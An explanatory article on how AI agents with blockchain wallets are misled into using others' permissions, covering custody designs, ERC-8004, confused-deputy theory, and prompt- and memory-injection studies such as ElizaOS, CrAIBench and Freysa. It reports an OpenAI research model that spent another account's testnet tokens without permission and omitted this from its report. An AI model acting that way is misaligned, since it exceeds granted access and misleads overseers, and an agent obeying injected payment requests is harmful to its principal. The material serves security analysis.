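# Lateral privilege escalation by AI agents with blockchain permissions

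## How an AI agent comes to hold authority on a blockchain

Lateral privilege escalation means gaining use of another identity's or system's permissions through an agent that already holds or can reach them. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web search, a mail account or, in the cases covered here, a cryptocurrency wallet. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent that can sign blockchain transactions can move its principal's money without a bank reviewing the order first, so anyone who steers the agent's choices can direct where the money goes.

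A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold in identical copies. These computers follow a fixed procedure to agree on the next batch of transactions, so the ledger needs no central bookkeeper. Ethereum, the chain where most standards for AI agents with blockchain permissions originate, also stores smart contracts, which are programs that run when a transaction calls them and that can hold their own funds.

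Many agents that work with blockchains have no authority. In their survey *SoK*, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) sort agents by how they treat a user's input. A conversational agent answers questions about balances and prices, and normally only reads data. An instruction-following agent turns an explicit command, such as a swap of one currency for another, into a transaction. A goal-directed agent receives an aim, such as a good return at a tolerable risk, and works towards it over many steps. The survey described this kind as largely experimental in 2025. In a later survey with the same short title, *SoK*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade agents by human oversight instead. At the lowest level, people take every action on the agent's advice. At higher levels, the agent executes types of transaction that people approved in advance, then a broad range of transactions under periodic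 review. At the top level, it manages a whole portfolio while people set only goals and constraints.

### One payment, from request to settlement

Suppose a small company tells its agent to pay a designer's invoice of 400 USDC, a token that its issuer redeems for US dollars. Romandini and colleagues divide the system that handles such a request into four layers, and the payment passes through all of them.

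The application layer, which is the chat window or form, turns the request into a structured query and passes it to the agent layer. There, the model reads the request and the invoice and drafts a plan to find the designer's address, check the balance, and send the money. Some systems put a validating component after the planner. Romandini and colleagues give the example of ElizaOS, a software framework for such agents, which calculates risk scores for proposed operations and blocks those that fall below a trust threshold set in its configuration.

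The model acts on the blockchain indirectly, by producing a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text that names a function, such as transfer, and specifies the token, recipient and amount. Ordinary software around the model reads the tool call and executes it. In the blockchain interaction layer, this software builds a transaction in the format the chain requires and gets a wallet to sign it. A system can require a person to approve the transaction at this point. The software then sends the signed transaction to the network, where it waits, visible to everyone, until a block includes it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that other traders can exploit this wait, profiting by placing their own transactions just before or after one they have seen. That matters more for a currency swap than for a plain payment.

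In the last layer, the chain's computers check the transaction. On Ethereum they verify that the signature belongs to the paying account, that the transaction carries the account's next serial number (so nobody can submit the same payment twice) and that the account can cover the fee. Then they run the token's contract, which confirms that the account holds at least 400 USDC and then updates the payer's and recipient's balances. If the paying account has its own rules, the computers run those too.

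The network has no record of the invoice, what the company asked for, which documents the model read, or why it chose that recipient. If someone had altered the invoice to show a different address, the resulting transaction would still have passed every check.

Prompt injection is text that a model takes as an instruction although its author has no authority to instruct it. A model receives both its principal's request and the contents of an invoice, web page or email as text through the same channel, and it cannot reliably tell an instruction from a passage that only reads like one. A chatbot that follows injected text may give a wrong answer, while an agent with a wallet may produce a valid signature on a payment that its principal never wanted.

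Little can be done after a transaction has gone wrong. Algithami compares a transaction with a call to an ordinary web service such as a weather forecast. The web call fetches information and does little harm if it goes wrong. The transaction changes the ledger, and once the network has finalised it, nobody can roll it back without breaking the assumptions on which the consensus rests. There are sometimes remedies, but a company that has lost 400 USDC cannot count on them. The recipient can send the money back, and issuers of some dollar tokens can freeze the tokens at a given address. In 2016 Ethereum's developers and users rewrote part of the ledger to undo the theft from an investment fund called The DAO, which split the chain in two.

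### Keys, accounts and standing permissions

The signature comes from a private key, a long secret number. Anyone who has the key can derive the matching public address, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the address. An ordinary account requires no authority beyond this key. Algithami describes the key as a bearer asset, because whoever holds it, or can have something signed with it, controls the assets. A company cannot cancel the key as it would an employee's bank card, so if the key leaks, the only remedy is to move the funds to a new account before the thief does.

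A smart-contract account is a blockchain account whose rules for accepting a transaction are written in code. Under ERC-4337, a widely used standard, authorising a transaction does not have to depend on holding one particular key. A request to spend goes to a shared entry contract, which calls a validation function in the account's code and proceeds only if that function accepts the request. The code can require two signatures above a certain amount, refuse unknown recipients, or let the owner replace a lost key. These rules can check only what is visible on the chain, namely amounts, addresses, times and the functions that a transaction calls. A rule that allows payments of up to 500 USDC to approved suppliers will therefore allow a payment within that limit for a forged invoice from an approved supplier.

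An account can also give away authority less visibly, through a token allowance, which is a standing permission for another address to take tokens from the account, up to a set amount. Exchanges and lending services on a blockchain depend on allowances, because a contract cannot otherwise collect the tokens that a user wants to trade. The token's contract records the allowance as a number for each pair of owner and spender. If the owner sets the number at 1,000 and the spender takes 300, the spender can take the remaining 700 at any later time without a new signature from the owner. A withdrawal succeeds as long as it exceeds neither the remaining allowance nor the owner's balance. Many applications request an unlimited allowance to spare users repeated approvals and fees. An agent that signs an unlimited allowance moves no money at that moment, but it gives the spender control of every such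 token the account holds or later receives, until somebody sets the allowance back to zero.

Organisations rarely leave large sums under one key. A treasury (funds held on a blockchain for an organisation) usually sits in a contract that releases money only when enough keyholders sign, such as three out of five, or when a members' vote passes. An agent may hold one of the five keys, in which case it cannot make a payment alone, but its signature counts towards the three. It may instead draw on an allowance that the treasury granted it for small expenses. If it only drafts the proposals that human signers approve, it has no formal authority, and its influence depends on how closely the signers read them.

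Contracts and agents both act on facts from outside the chain. A contract cannot look up the price of gold or the weather, so it relies on a data feed, or oracle, which writes such facts to the blockchain. A lending contract that sells a borrower's collateral when its price falls uses whatever price the feed reports. Agents read feeds too, and they read news and market commentary as well as numbers. Romandini and colleagues list news and commentary among the inputs that help an agent match its decisions to current conditions. Someone who can write to a feed can therefore influence what key holders do without having a key or an allowance.

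### Who holds the key

In the simplest custody arrangement, the agent's own software holds the private key. Mao and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source framework, as an example of the agent as wallet-holder, in which the language model controls keys directly or has delegated authority to sign. This arrangement is easy to build and needs no third party. But the program that holds the key also reads text from strangers, so an attacker can take the funds by tricking the agent into revealing the key or signing a transaction. Any spending limit exists only in the agent's instructions or in the code around the model, and anyone who obtains the key can ignore it.

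A signing service keeps the private key away from the agent. MetaMask, a wallet maker, uses the term server wallet for a backend that manages private keys on behalf of an application or agent. The agent authenticates itself, submits a request and receives a signature, while the key stays in a secure environment. Some custodians also split the signing power among several machines so that no single break-in exposes it. These measures protect well against key theft but less well against a misled agent, because its requests are still properly authenticated and neither the service nor the blockchain can tell why it made them. The operator can, however, set a policy at the service, such as a daily cap, and can cut the agent off there without moving any funds. The cap holds only as long as the service enforces it, because the blockchain receives an ordinary signature whether or not the request exceeds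 the cap.

An account contract puts the limits on the chain. The principal keeps the main key, and the contract accepts the agent's key only for stated purposes. The agent's key can be a session key, which works for certain actions until it expires. Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, recommends scoped and time-bound signing access over a raw private key. Every computer that processes the transaction applies the limits, so an attacker who compromises a server or misleads the model still cannot exceed them. However, somebody must decide in advance what the agent will need, and a flaw in the contract's code can put the account's assets at risk. The limits also do not make the agent any harder to mislead about the actions they allow.

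These arrangements can be combined. A signing service may hold the key to which an account contract has granted limited rights. An attacker with the agent's login can then do only what both the service's policy and the contract allow. This seems to be the strongest of the common designs, although the operator has to keep two sets of rules in agreement.

### What an ERC-8004 entry records

A key proves control of an address, but not whose agent is behind it or whether that agent does decent work. In August 2025, *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed an Ethereum standard for providing this information. According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, the standard's authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, and the project's website describes it as "an agent discovery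 and trust protocol". The standard consists of three registries, which are contracts that anyone can read.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a unique token. A revised text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* proposal identifies an agent by the type of chain, the chain's number, the registry's address and the agent's number in that registry. The token points to a registration file, which gives the agent's name, a description and the network addresses where other programs can reach it. Whoever owns the token owns the agent's entry, and can transfer it or appoint operators to manage it.

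After a job, a client posts a score to the reputation registry, optionally with tags and a link to a longer report. The client can later revoke the feedback, which marks it without deleting it, and anyone may attach a response. The validation registry is for independent checks. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and points it to the data for finished work. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof, and then files a result between 0 and 100. According to the text, the scheme can tie a registration file to an entry, but it cannot guarantee that the capabilities advertised in the file work or are harmless.

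In the standard's first draft, an entry joined a number, a web domain and a blockchain address. Only that address could alter the entry, so the key an agent worked with also controlled its identity. The revised text gave control to the token's owner and made the wallet optional metadata. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed contracts, in which a new entry's wallet field starts with the owner's address. Changing it requires signed consent from the new wallet, which proves that the same party controls both the entry and the wallet. When the token passes to a new owner, the field is cleared, so payments for the agent stop going to the previous owner.

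Xiong and colleagues call this wallet the agent's payout address. Quicknode (2026), another infrastructure company, describes it as the address the agent uses to sign and act, and warns that people often confuse it with the administrator's address, which owns the token. The registry only records the wallet's address. It does not give the wallet funds or rights over anyone else's funds, and it does not control what the wallet signs. If nobody changes the default by setting a separate wallet, and the agent works from the owner's account, a misled agent can give away its own identity along with its money.

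### Identity without permission

The text of ERC-8004 contains no spending limit and no way to mark a transaction as an agent's. Its only revocation function withdraws feedback, and it states that payments are "not covered here". Xiong and colleagues do not mention a limit in their account of the deployed contracts either. Mao and colleagues nevertheless describe the standard in their survey as an interface for agent-controlled token operations that introduces "spending limits" and revocation mechanisms, and that lets contracts apply different rules to transactions started by humans and by agents. A developer who believed the survey could register an agent, give it a funded wallet and wrongly suppose that its spending was capped. MetaMask's documentation also describes ERC-8004 loosely, as a standard for how agents express what they intend to do, although the registration file lists what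 an agent offers and contains no intended transactions.

Other instruments set limits of that kind. Ethereum's *ERC-8196*, a separate proposal, defines a policy that names an agent and an owner, sets a maximum value per transaction and an expiry date, and can be revoked through a dedicated function. Such a policy authorises the agent by stating what it may do and tying that statement to a mechanism that refuses anything else. An ERC-8004 entry only identifies the agent, much as a company register lists a company without giving anyone authority over its bank account. A wallet with no entry can spend freely, and a well-reviewed agent may have no authority to spend. Another contract can check the registries and reject callers with no entry or a poor score, but that rule belongs to the contract and is not part of ERC-8004.

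A misled agent passes both tests, because its entry is genuine and its key is entitled to sign, but it chooses the wrong payment. Removing the entry would not help, and Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* notes that the standard has no mechanism for doing so, which means clients can only stop using an agent or leave bad feedback. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, calls for further safeguards when an agent pays, namely human authorisation and limits that others can verify cryptographically.

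ERC-8004 came into use before its text was final. Its identity and reputation registries have run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026, and by 13 May they held more than 170,000 agents across three chains, though that count is a poor guide to how many of them work. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed main-network deployment of the validation registry up to that date, and *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, the documentation for Base, one of the three chains, lists only the other two contracts. The proposal began with the status "Draft". In May 2026, someone replying in the forum discussion of *ERC-8126*, a standard for verifying registered agents, said that ERC-8004 was still a draft and that its validation registry was being refined. By June, *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) was marked "Final". It requires ERC-8004, so the older proposal may also have advanced since May.

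Some protocols deal specifically with payment. With x402, which Coinbase initiated, a web server answers an agent's request with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable payment instructions; the agent pays and repeats the request. The instructions come from the payee, and unless the wallet has its own limits, the model alone decides whether to pay. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, has a wider scope. Mao and colleagues describe it as a layer over both blockchain and conventional payment systems, in which agents negotiate over a structured description of the desired payment before they commit to it.

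## What counts as lateral privilege escalation

In computer security, privilege escalation means obtaining rights that the owner of a system did not grant. Security engineers usually divide it into vertical and horizontal escalation. In vertical escalation, a user gains a higher level of access, for instance when someone with an ordinary account on a company server obtains administrator rights. In horizontal escalation, a user gains the access of another user at the same level, as when one bank customer opens another customer's statements. A related term, lateral movement, refers to an intruder moving from one compromised machine on a network to others, often with passwords found on the first.

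These terms only partly fit an agent with a wallet. Blockchain addresses have no ranks, and what an address can do depends on the accounts it signs for and the allowances others have given it. A stranger who gets a company's agent to pay him has gained the use of the company's permission through a program that was entitled to use it. He still has only his own key, and he has not become an administrator or logged in as the company. "Lateral" here refers to that step from one identity or system to another. In computer security, a program misused this way has been called a "confused deputy" since 1988.

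### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

That year, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so they gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

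Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. Making the compiler refuse to write to other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there. Blocking that one file name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and somebody would have had to add every new one to a list of blocked names. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the engineers added the licence. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer lent it authority for the job, and Tymshare gave it authority for the statistics, but the compiler could not specify which to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the fix did not extend easily to permissions other than file access. Hardy preferred capability systems,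 in which a program refers to a file by presenting the permission to use it.

A confused deputy is a program led to use its authority by someone who lacks that authority. This happens easily when the program has what Miller, Yee and Shapiro call ambient authority in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. When a program on a Unix computer asks to open a file, it doesn't present a particular credential or state on whose behalf it is asking. The request succeeds if any authority the program has is sufficient.

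Wallet tools often work the same way, because the software around the model signs whatever payment the tool call names, whether the idea came from the principal or from a sentence in an invoice. An agent with several wallets has to choose a key, so its authority is not ambient in Miller and colleagues' strict sense. But that choice offers little protection, because a signature identifies the account that pays, not the person who wanted the payment made.

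Tymshare's switch would also work less well for an agent than it did for the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which authority each write should use and needed only a way to express it, but an agent often lacks that knowledge. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the doubt in traditional cases is about which principal the deputy serves, while with agents it is about what the principal intended. A model that has read a forged invoice may choose the right key and still pay the forger, because it treats the payment as what its principal asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other differences from Hardy's case: a model's decision depends on its prompt and varies by chance, authority passes along a chain of people, operators, subordinate agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command.

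In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave what they describe as the first formal characterisation of programs free of confused deputy attacks, and related it to information-flow integrity. Standard information-flow integrity requires that untrusted input have no effect on trusted results. An agent that pays invoices cannot meet that requirement, because an invoice from outside is supposed to affect what it pays. A usable test for agents therefore has to allow untrusted input some influence and identify when that influence goes too far.

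### Comparing permission with effect

For any text that an agent reads, let A be the set of effects its writer has permission to cause, and let C be the set of effects the writer can cause through the agent by choosing the text. Escalation is C \ A, the effects in C that are not in A. It is lateral when one of those effects uses the permissions of an identity or system other than the writer's own.

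The set A includes what the writer can do with his own keys and what others have agreed to let him cause. The designer with the 400 USDC invoice has no key to the company's account, but the company has agreed to pay for the work, so a payment of 400 USDC belongs to A. If the account allows payments of up to 500 USDC to approved suppliers, and the designer words an invoice so that the agent pays the full 500, the extra 100 USDC is escalation. If somebody else forged the invoice, the whole payment is escalation.

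What belongs in A depends on what people agreed to, regardless of what the software accepts. If A contained every transaction that an account's code allows, no valid transaction could count as escalation. Some blockchain users take roughly that view, which they sum up as "code is law". They then have no term for what happens to a company when its agent pays a forger.

C covers what could happen as well as what has happened. Nobody can prove which texts a given model will follow, so a cautious reviewer assumes the worst case and counts everything the agent's tools and keys allow. A stranger has no permissions, so under this assumption his possible escalation is as large as the agent's whole authority. The actual escalation is usually smaller, since models often refuse suspicious requests, but a reviewer can work out the worst case before anyone attacks.

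*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment, and the agent passes this request to a finance agent without passing on the job's read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The payment lies outside A because the message's sender only had permission to have the message summarised. It is lateral because it used the finance agent's credential, which neither the sender nor the summarising job was entitled to use. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent with few rights forges or forwards a message and an agent with more rights accepts it as legitimate.

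Escalation is not always lateral. Suppose a trading service instructs its agent never to trade with borrowed money, and a customer persuades the agent to make such a trade in the customer's own account. The customer has gone beyond what the service allows but has not used anyone else's permissions.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate test, which it applies to each action separately. An action is secure if the agent is still pursuing an objective that the user set and was allowed to set, the action serves that objective, the instructions behind it come from an acceptable source, and information flows only where permissions allow. A website's instruction to bake a dish at 350°F passes because the user asked for help with cooking, even though nobody has authenticated the website. In a harder example, a recipe page also tells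 the agent which of the user's payment methods to use for the ingredients. The paper classes following that instruction as a violation, even though the purchase serves the task, because only the user may choose how to pay.

Siu and colleagues' final formula does not support that verdict. It accepts an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, but it also separately requires every action to serve the task, so the condition on sources never rules out anything further. The recipe's choice of payment method passes unless the condition on information flows rules it out. Comparing A with C gives the verdict they wanted, because the recipe's author has permission to influence which ingredients the agent buys but not to choose how the user pays.

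Some papers give these terms other meanings. Siu and colleagues reserve "confused deputy" for a logged-in user who gets an agent to exceed that user's rights, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary and receives it because the agent has access to the personnel database. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an agent that injected content has manipulated into serving an attacker. Both are escalation by the test above, which depends on the writer's permissions and not on whether the writer has logged in. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) uses "instruction privilege escalation" for text that ends up at a higher instruction level than it entered at, so that a model treats material from a file as though the user had typed it. This changes the text's standing and may help an attacker towards someone else's permissions, but it can happen without anyone misusing a permission.

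### Hard cases

Stealing an agent's key is not lateral privilege escalation, because the thief can sign transactions without the agent. *Delegation Without Trust* also lists stolen credentials separately from manipulated agents. The two require different responses. The owner of a stolen key has to move the funds to a new account, while the owner of a manipulated agent may find that the key is safe but its permissions are too broad. Both can occur in the same attack. If hostile text leads an agent to reveal its key, the disclosure is escalation, but the withdrawals that follow are ordinary use of a stolen key.

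A faulty contract can lose money with no agent involved. Suppose an exchange contract holds token allowances from thousands of customers, and a bug lets any caller direct those allowances. The contract is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it uses its customers' permissions for someone who has none. However, it is not an agent, because no language model chooses its actions, and the fix is to correct the code and cancel the allowances. If a hostile text leads an agent to send its principal's money to such a contract, the text's writer has caused that transfer through the agent. The transfer is escalation even though the loss also required a bug.

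Cases in which a user is deceived are harder to classify. When a fraudulent website persuades a person to approve a payment from his own wallet, no agent is involved. In other cases, an agent prepares the payment and the person only confirms it. If hostile text has led the agent to describe a payment to a stranger as a payment to the designer, the person has consented only to pay the designer. The writer of that text has therefore escalated through the agent, despite a genuine human approval. If the agent displayed the stranger's address accurately and the person confirmed without reading it, this is still escalation under the test, because the writer had no permission to receive the money. More of the misplaced trust lay with the person in this case, but the test does not settle who should bear the loss.

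Freysa, a game that opened on 22 November 2024, looks like an obvious example of escalation. Players paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a prize pool and had a tool for transferring the whole pool to the sender, which would end the game. Anyone could inspect the code and the agent's instructions. *0xfreysa/agent* (Willison, 2024) reports that by the end, 195 participants had sent 482 messages, the price of a message had risen to $444.36, and the winner received about $45,000. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), which gives the higher figure in its title, reports that the winner led the agent to misinterpret its function for approving transfers.

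Willison calls the game a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes the release of the money as "unauthorized" in a summary labelled as AI-generated. Comparing A with C gives a different result, because the game's makers controlled the pool and had invited every paying player to win it by persuading the agent. The transfer therefore belonged to A, and the winner gained only what the makers had offered. It would have been escalation if the same message had also emptied a wallet outside the game. Freysa is still good evidence that persuading an agent can move real money, but a contest with public instructions and one success in 482 messages gives little idea of how often this would work elsewhere.

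The last case involved no outside attacker. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading application. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the task included getting the code to run on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum where transactions still incur fees but the tokens have no real value. OpenAI's report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, states that the company "supplied no funded wallet" and gave no permission to spend from accounts that the model found by itself. After failing to obtain free test tokens, the model gained access to someone else's account and paid the fees from it.

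According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the reasoning log shows that the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that spending the tokens was acceptable, partly because they had no real-world value. Its final report omitted the spending, which OpenAI discovered on 25 September during an audit of earlier runs. OpenAI concluded that a model may decide for itself that an action will do little harm and take it without the owner's consent.

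OpenAI set the task that led the model to spend this account holder's tokens, which OpenAI had no right to spend. The spending was an effect outside A and used another identity's permissions, so it counts as lateral privilege escalation, although nobody intended it. It does not fit Hardy's description, because nobody who lacked authority had led the model to misuse authority that it already held. Siu and colleagues describe a closer match, which they call task drift. In their example, a cooking assistant asked to order ingredients also buys a skillet because the recipe recommends a brand of pan, though no outside source told it to buy one. Unlike the OpenAI model, which spent a third party's tokens, the assistant spends its own user's money.

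The case is worth including for a practical reason, though some readers will find the word "escalation" a stretch when nobody set out to escalate. Limits on what the model could reach would have worked, while a filter for hostile text would have found nothing to remove. Grigera Naón reports that OpenAI chose such limits, blocking internet access during similar tests, and also extended its monitoring to alert security staff if a model goes online without permission.

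### Is this only prompt injection under a new name?

A fair objection to the term "lateral privilege escalation" is that it adds little to "prompt injection", which is older and better known. When an agent has one wallet and a stranger's text leads it to make a payment, both terms describe the same event.

Prompt injection describes what happens to a model, while escalation describes what a writer obtains, and either can occur without the other. Freysa's winner used prompt injection techniques but did not escalate privileges. The OpenAI model escalated without any injection. Someone who writes a false price to a data feed can do the same, because the feed contains no instruction and the agent may reason correctly from that price to a ruinous sale.

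Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, starts from the same distinction. He takes it as given that text can mislead a model and asks what the surrounding software does with the resulting tool call. He examined the public code of three widely used toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none of them checks each call and refuses it if the agent is not allowed to use that amount or recipient.

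In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output in advance as a request to redirect payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default software carried out the request. When he sent the same request through his own checking program, the program refused it because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. The model was equally compromised both times, but the attacker succeeded only without the check. Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own tool, and the demonstration proves a point of logic but does not measure how often such attacks succeed. He observes that the point also holds for other causes, since a model corrupted during training could produce the same tool call without any hostile text in its input.

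The distinction also affects how to read statistics on prompt injection. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which hostile text posed as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19 per cent. The test environment blocked the actions, so these figures measure only attempts. A company with a cheap model and tight permissions might lose less than one with a flagship model and an unlimited allowance, so attempt rates alone do not show how much a company could lose.

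Comparing A with C therefore leads an agent's operator to look at permissions as well as the model's gullibility, because the operator can change permissions but can do little about gullibility. The operator also has to identify whose permission each effect would use. The holder may be a customer, a treasury or a second agent that nobody had considered part of the system.

Deciding what belongs in A is difficult. A company can list its suppliers and the sums it owes them, but it can hardly state in advance how much a market commentator may influence its investments, because it wants the agent to take good commentary into account and does not yet know which commentary is good. If an honest but mistaken article leads the agent to sell, most people would call that a bad investment, but if the commentator wrote the article to make agents sell so that he could buy cheaply, most would call it manipulation.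 The text and the sale could be identical in both cases. Only the commentator's purpose would differ, and the agent cannot observe that purpose, nor does the blockchain record it.

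## How hostile text reaches an agent that can sign

An agent cannot do useful work without reading text from people who have no authority over it. It has to read an invoice to pay it, a token's name to trade it and a customer's message to answer it. These channels differ in who can write to them, how long the text stays there and why the agent reads it. Those differences affect how easily an attacker can try to mislead the agent and how often the same text can work.

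### Posts, messages and documents

Anyone with an account can write a public post, and the post stays up until its author or the platform deletes it. An agent that runs a social media account reads replies so it can answer them, and a trading agent reads posts to gauge market sentiment.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected ElizaOS to an X account and gave it a wallet on the Sepolia test network. When a reply asked the agent to transfer 0.001 ether, it did. They repeated the attack on Ethereum's main network, where the agent sent real ether. ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the model, so no key leaked, but the model could still order a payment.

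Private messages and emails work much the same way, except that the sender needs the recipient's address. They also last longer in practice, because an agent searching a mailbox can come across a message from years ago.

The text on a web page can come from its owner or from anyone whose comment, review or advertisement appears there. It may have changed since a developer last checked it, and an agent looking for a fact will read whatever is there now. Invoices can come from suppliers or from anyone who knows where a company receives them, and companies keep invoices for years.

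*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested hostile text in business documents that models turned into structured records. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 attempts (65.1 per cent) overall and in 62.8 per cent of procurement attempts. Attacks that aimed to falsify the output succeeded more often, in 74 per cent of procurement trials. These rates measure corrupted records, not stolen money, but a payment agent that copies a false recipient from such a record can send funds to the wrong party without further manipulation.

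### Text on the blockchain itself

Anyone who pays a fee can create a token and choose its name. People can also attach text to some transactions, write descriptions of digital collectibles and submit proposals for an organisation to vote on. An agent reads such text when it checks what an account holds, chooses a token to trade or decides how to vote. Anyone can send a token to any address unasked, and the token's name then appears among the account's holdings. Patlan and colleagues list blockchain data among the sources an attacker can poison, although their demonstrations used social media and stored memory.

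Once the network has finalised a transaction, any text in it stays in every copy of the ledger and nobody can remove it, whereas a platform can delete a post and a mail provider can block a sender. Services that display blockchain data can hide known spam, but this protects only the agents that read the data through them. The attacker pays once and gets another attempt, at no extra cost, each time another agent reads the text. A text that fails against a strong model today may succeed next year, when somebody connects a cheaper, weaker model to a wallet.

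The permanence of on-chain text also helps investigators a little, because the ledger shows which address published a text and when. But that address may be new and have no known link to a person.

Other text looks permanent but can be changed. Storage on a blockchain is expensive, so an entry often contains only a link to a file on an ordinary server. An ERC-8004 entry may link to an agent's registration file this way. Unless the link includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, whoever runs the server can replace the file after a reviewer has approved it.

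### Tools and other agents

A tool's operator can write to the agent through the tool's output, and so can anyone whose data the tool passes on. The agent requested the output, so the text looks relevant. The output normally lasts for one task. The model also reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, and that description stays in place until the operator changes it.

Developers share tools and packages of instructions, often called skills, through public registries. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how a single malicious entry in such a registry can spread to every agent that installs community skills automatically. Checking that nobody altered the file in transit does not help, because the text that leads a model to do harm was already in the file when its author published it.

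Agents also write to each other, since developers often split a job among several of them. Anyone who can influence one agent can therefore reach the next through it, and the text lasts as long as the conversation or log that holds it. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested 18 models with six malicious prompts. Some models resisted a harmful request made directly but carried it out when a fellow agent made it, apparently treating membership of the same system as authority. The wallet agent Bankrbot made a transfer in response to a post by another agent, the chatbot Grok. A registry such as ERC-8004 can help an agent identify who sent a message, but the sender may still be repeating a stranger's words.

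### False memories

Many agents store past conversations to continue a task or remember a preference. Anyone whose conversation the agent records can write to this memory, and so can anyone who breaks into the database. The text stays there until somebody deletes it, and the agent treats it as a true account of what happened before.

Patlan and colleagues write the context in which a model makes a decision at time *t* as *c<sub>t</sub>* = (*p<sub>t</sub>*, *d<sub>t</sub>*, *k*, *h<sub>t</sub>*), where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the user's prompts, *d<sub>t</sub>* is data from outside, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the history of earlier interactions. The model assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions in that context, and an attacker adds text to one part of the context to make a harmful sequence likely. Ordinary prompt injection changes *p* or *d*, while memory injection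 changes *h*. The attacker may not need access to the database to change *h*, because the agent itself saves its conversations to the history, and hostile text from an earlier message can then reappear in the context for later decisions.

Researchers found a weakness in ElizaOS while testing a defence against hostile posts on X. They marked posts as untrusted data and told the model not to obey them, which stopped the simple attack. The defence failed if the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, because the similar payment in the model's history made the new request look routine. ElizaOS also kept one memory for all users and platforms, so the researchers could plant a false record through Discord that affected transfers requested on X. When a user later made an ordinary transfer request on X, the agent sent test ether to the attacker's address. The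 user had no reason to check Discord.

To measure the effect, they built a benchmark, CrAIBench. Its main part has 564 attack cases and 135 multi-step tasks covering transfers, trading and votes. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 with three sets of standing instructions: a plain one, one with security warnings, and one that required the user's confirmation before any transaction. The core text of each attack was the same whether it appeared in a tool's output or in the agent's memory.

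Pooled over all tasks and instructions, about 1.4 per cent of injections through tool outputs succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, compared with 55.1 per cent of attacks through memory. Requiring confirmation lowered the success rates of attacks but also reduced the number of tasks completed. On trading tasks, it cut GPT-4o's failures under memory attack from 96 to 44 per cent, but the number of tasks the model completed without any attack fell from 68 to 11 out of 78.

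The gap between the two channels probably overstates how much more dangerous memory is. The benchmark starts with the false memory already in place, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to plant one. It also places memories alongside the user's request, while the other attacks arrive in tool outputs, which models learn to rely on less. Some of the gap may come from this placement, but real agents often place memories the same way, so their users would face the same problem.

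Further training helped more than instructions did. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 5,200 examples, some with planted memories. In simple one-step tasks, the success rate of 121 attacks fell from 85.1 to 1.7 per cent. The attacks resembled those in the training data, so the result does not show how the model would fare against an attacker who studied the defence to get around it.

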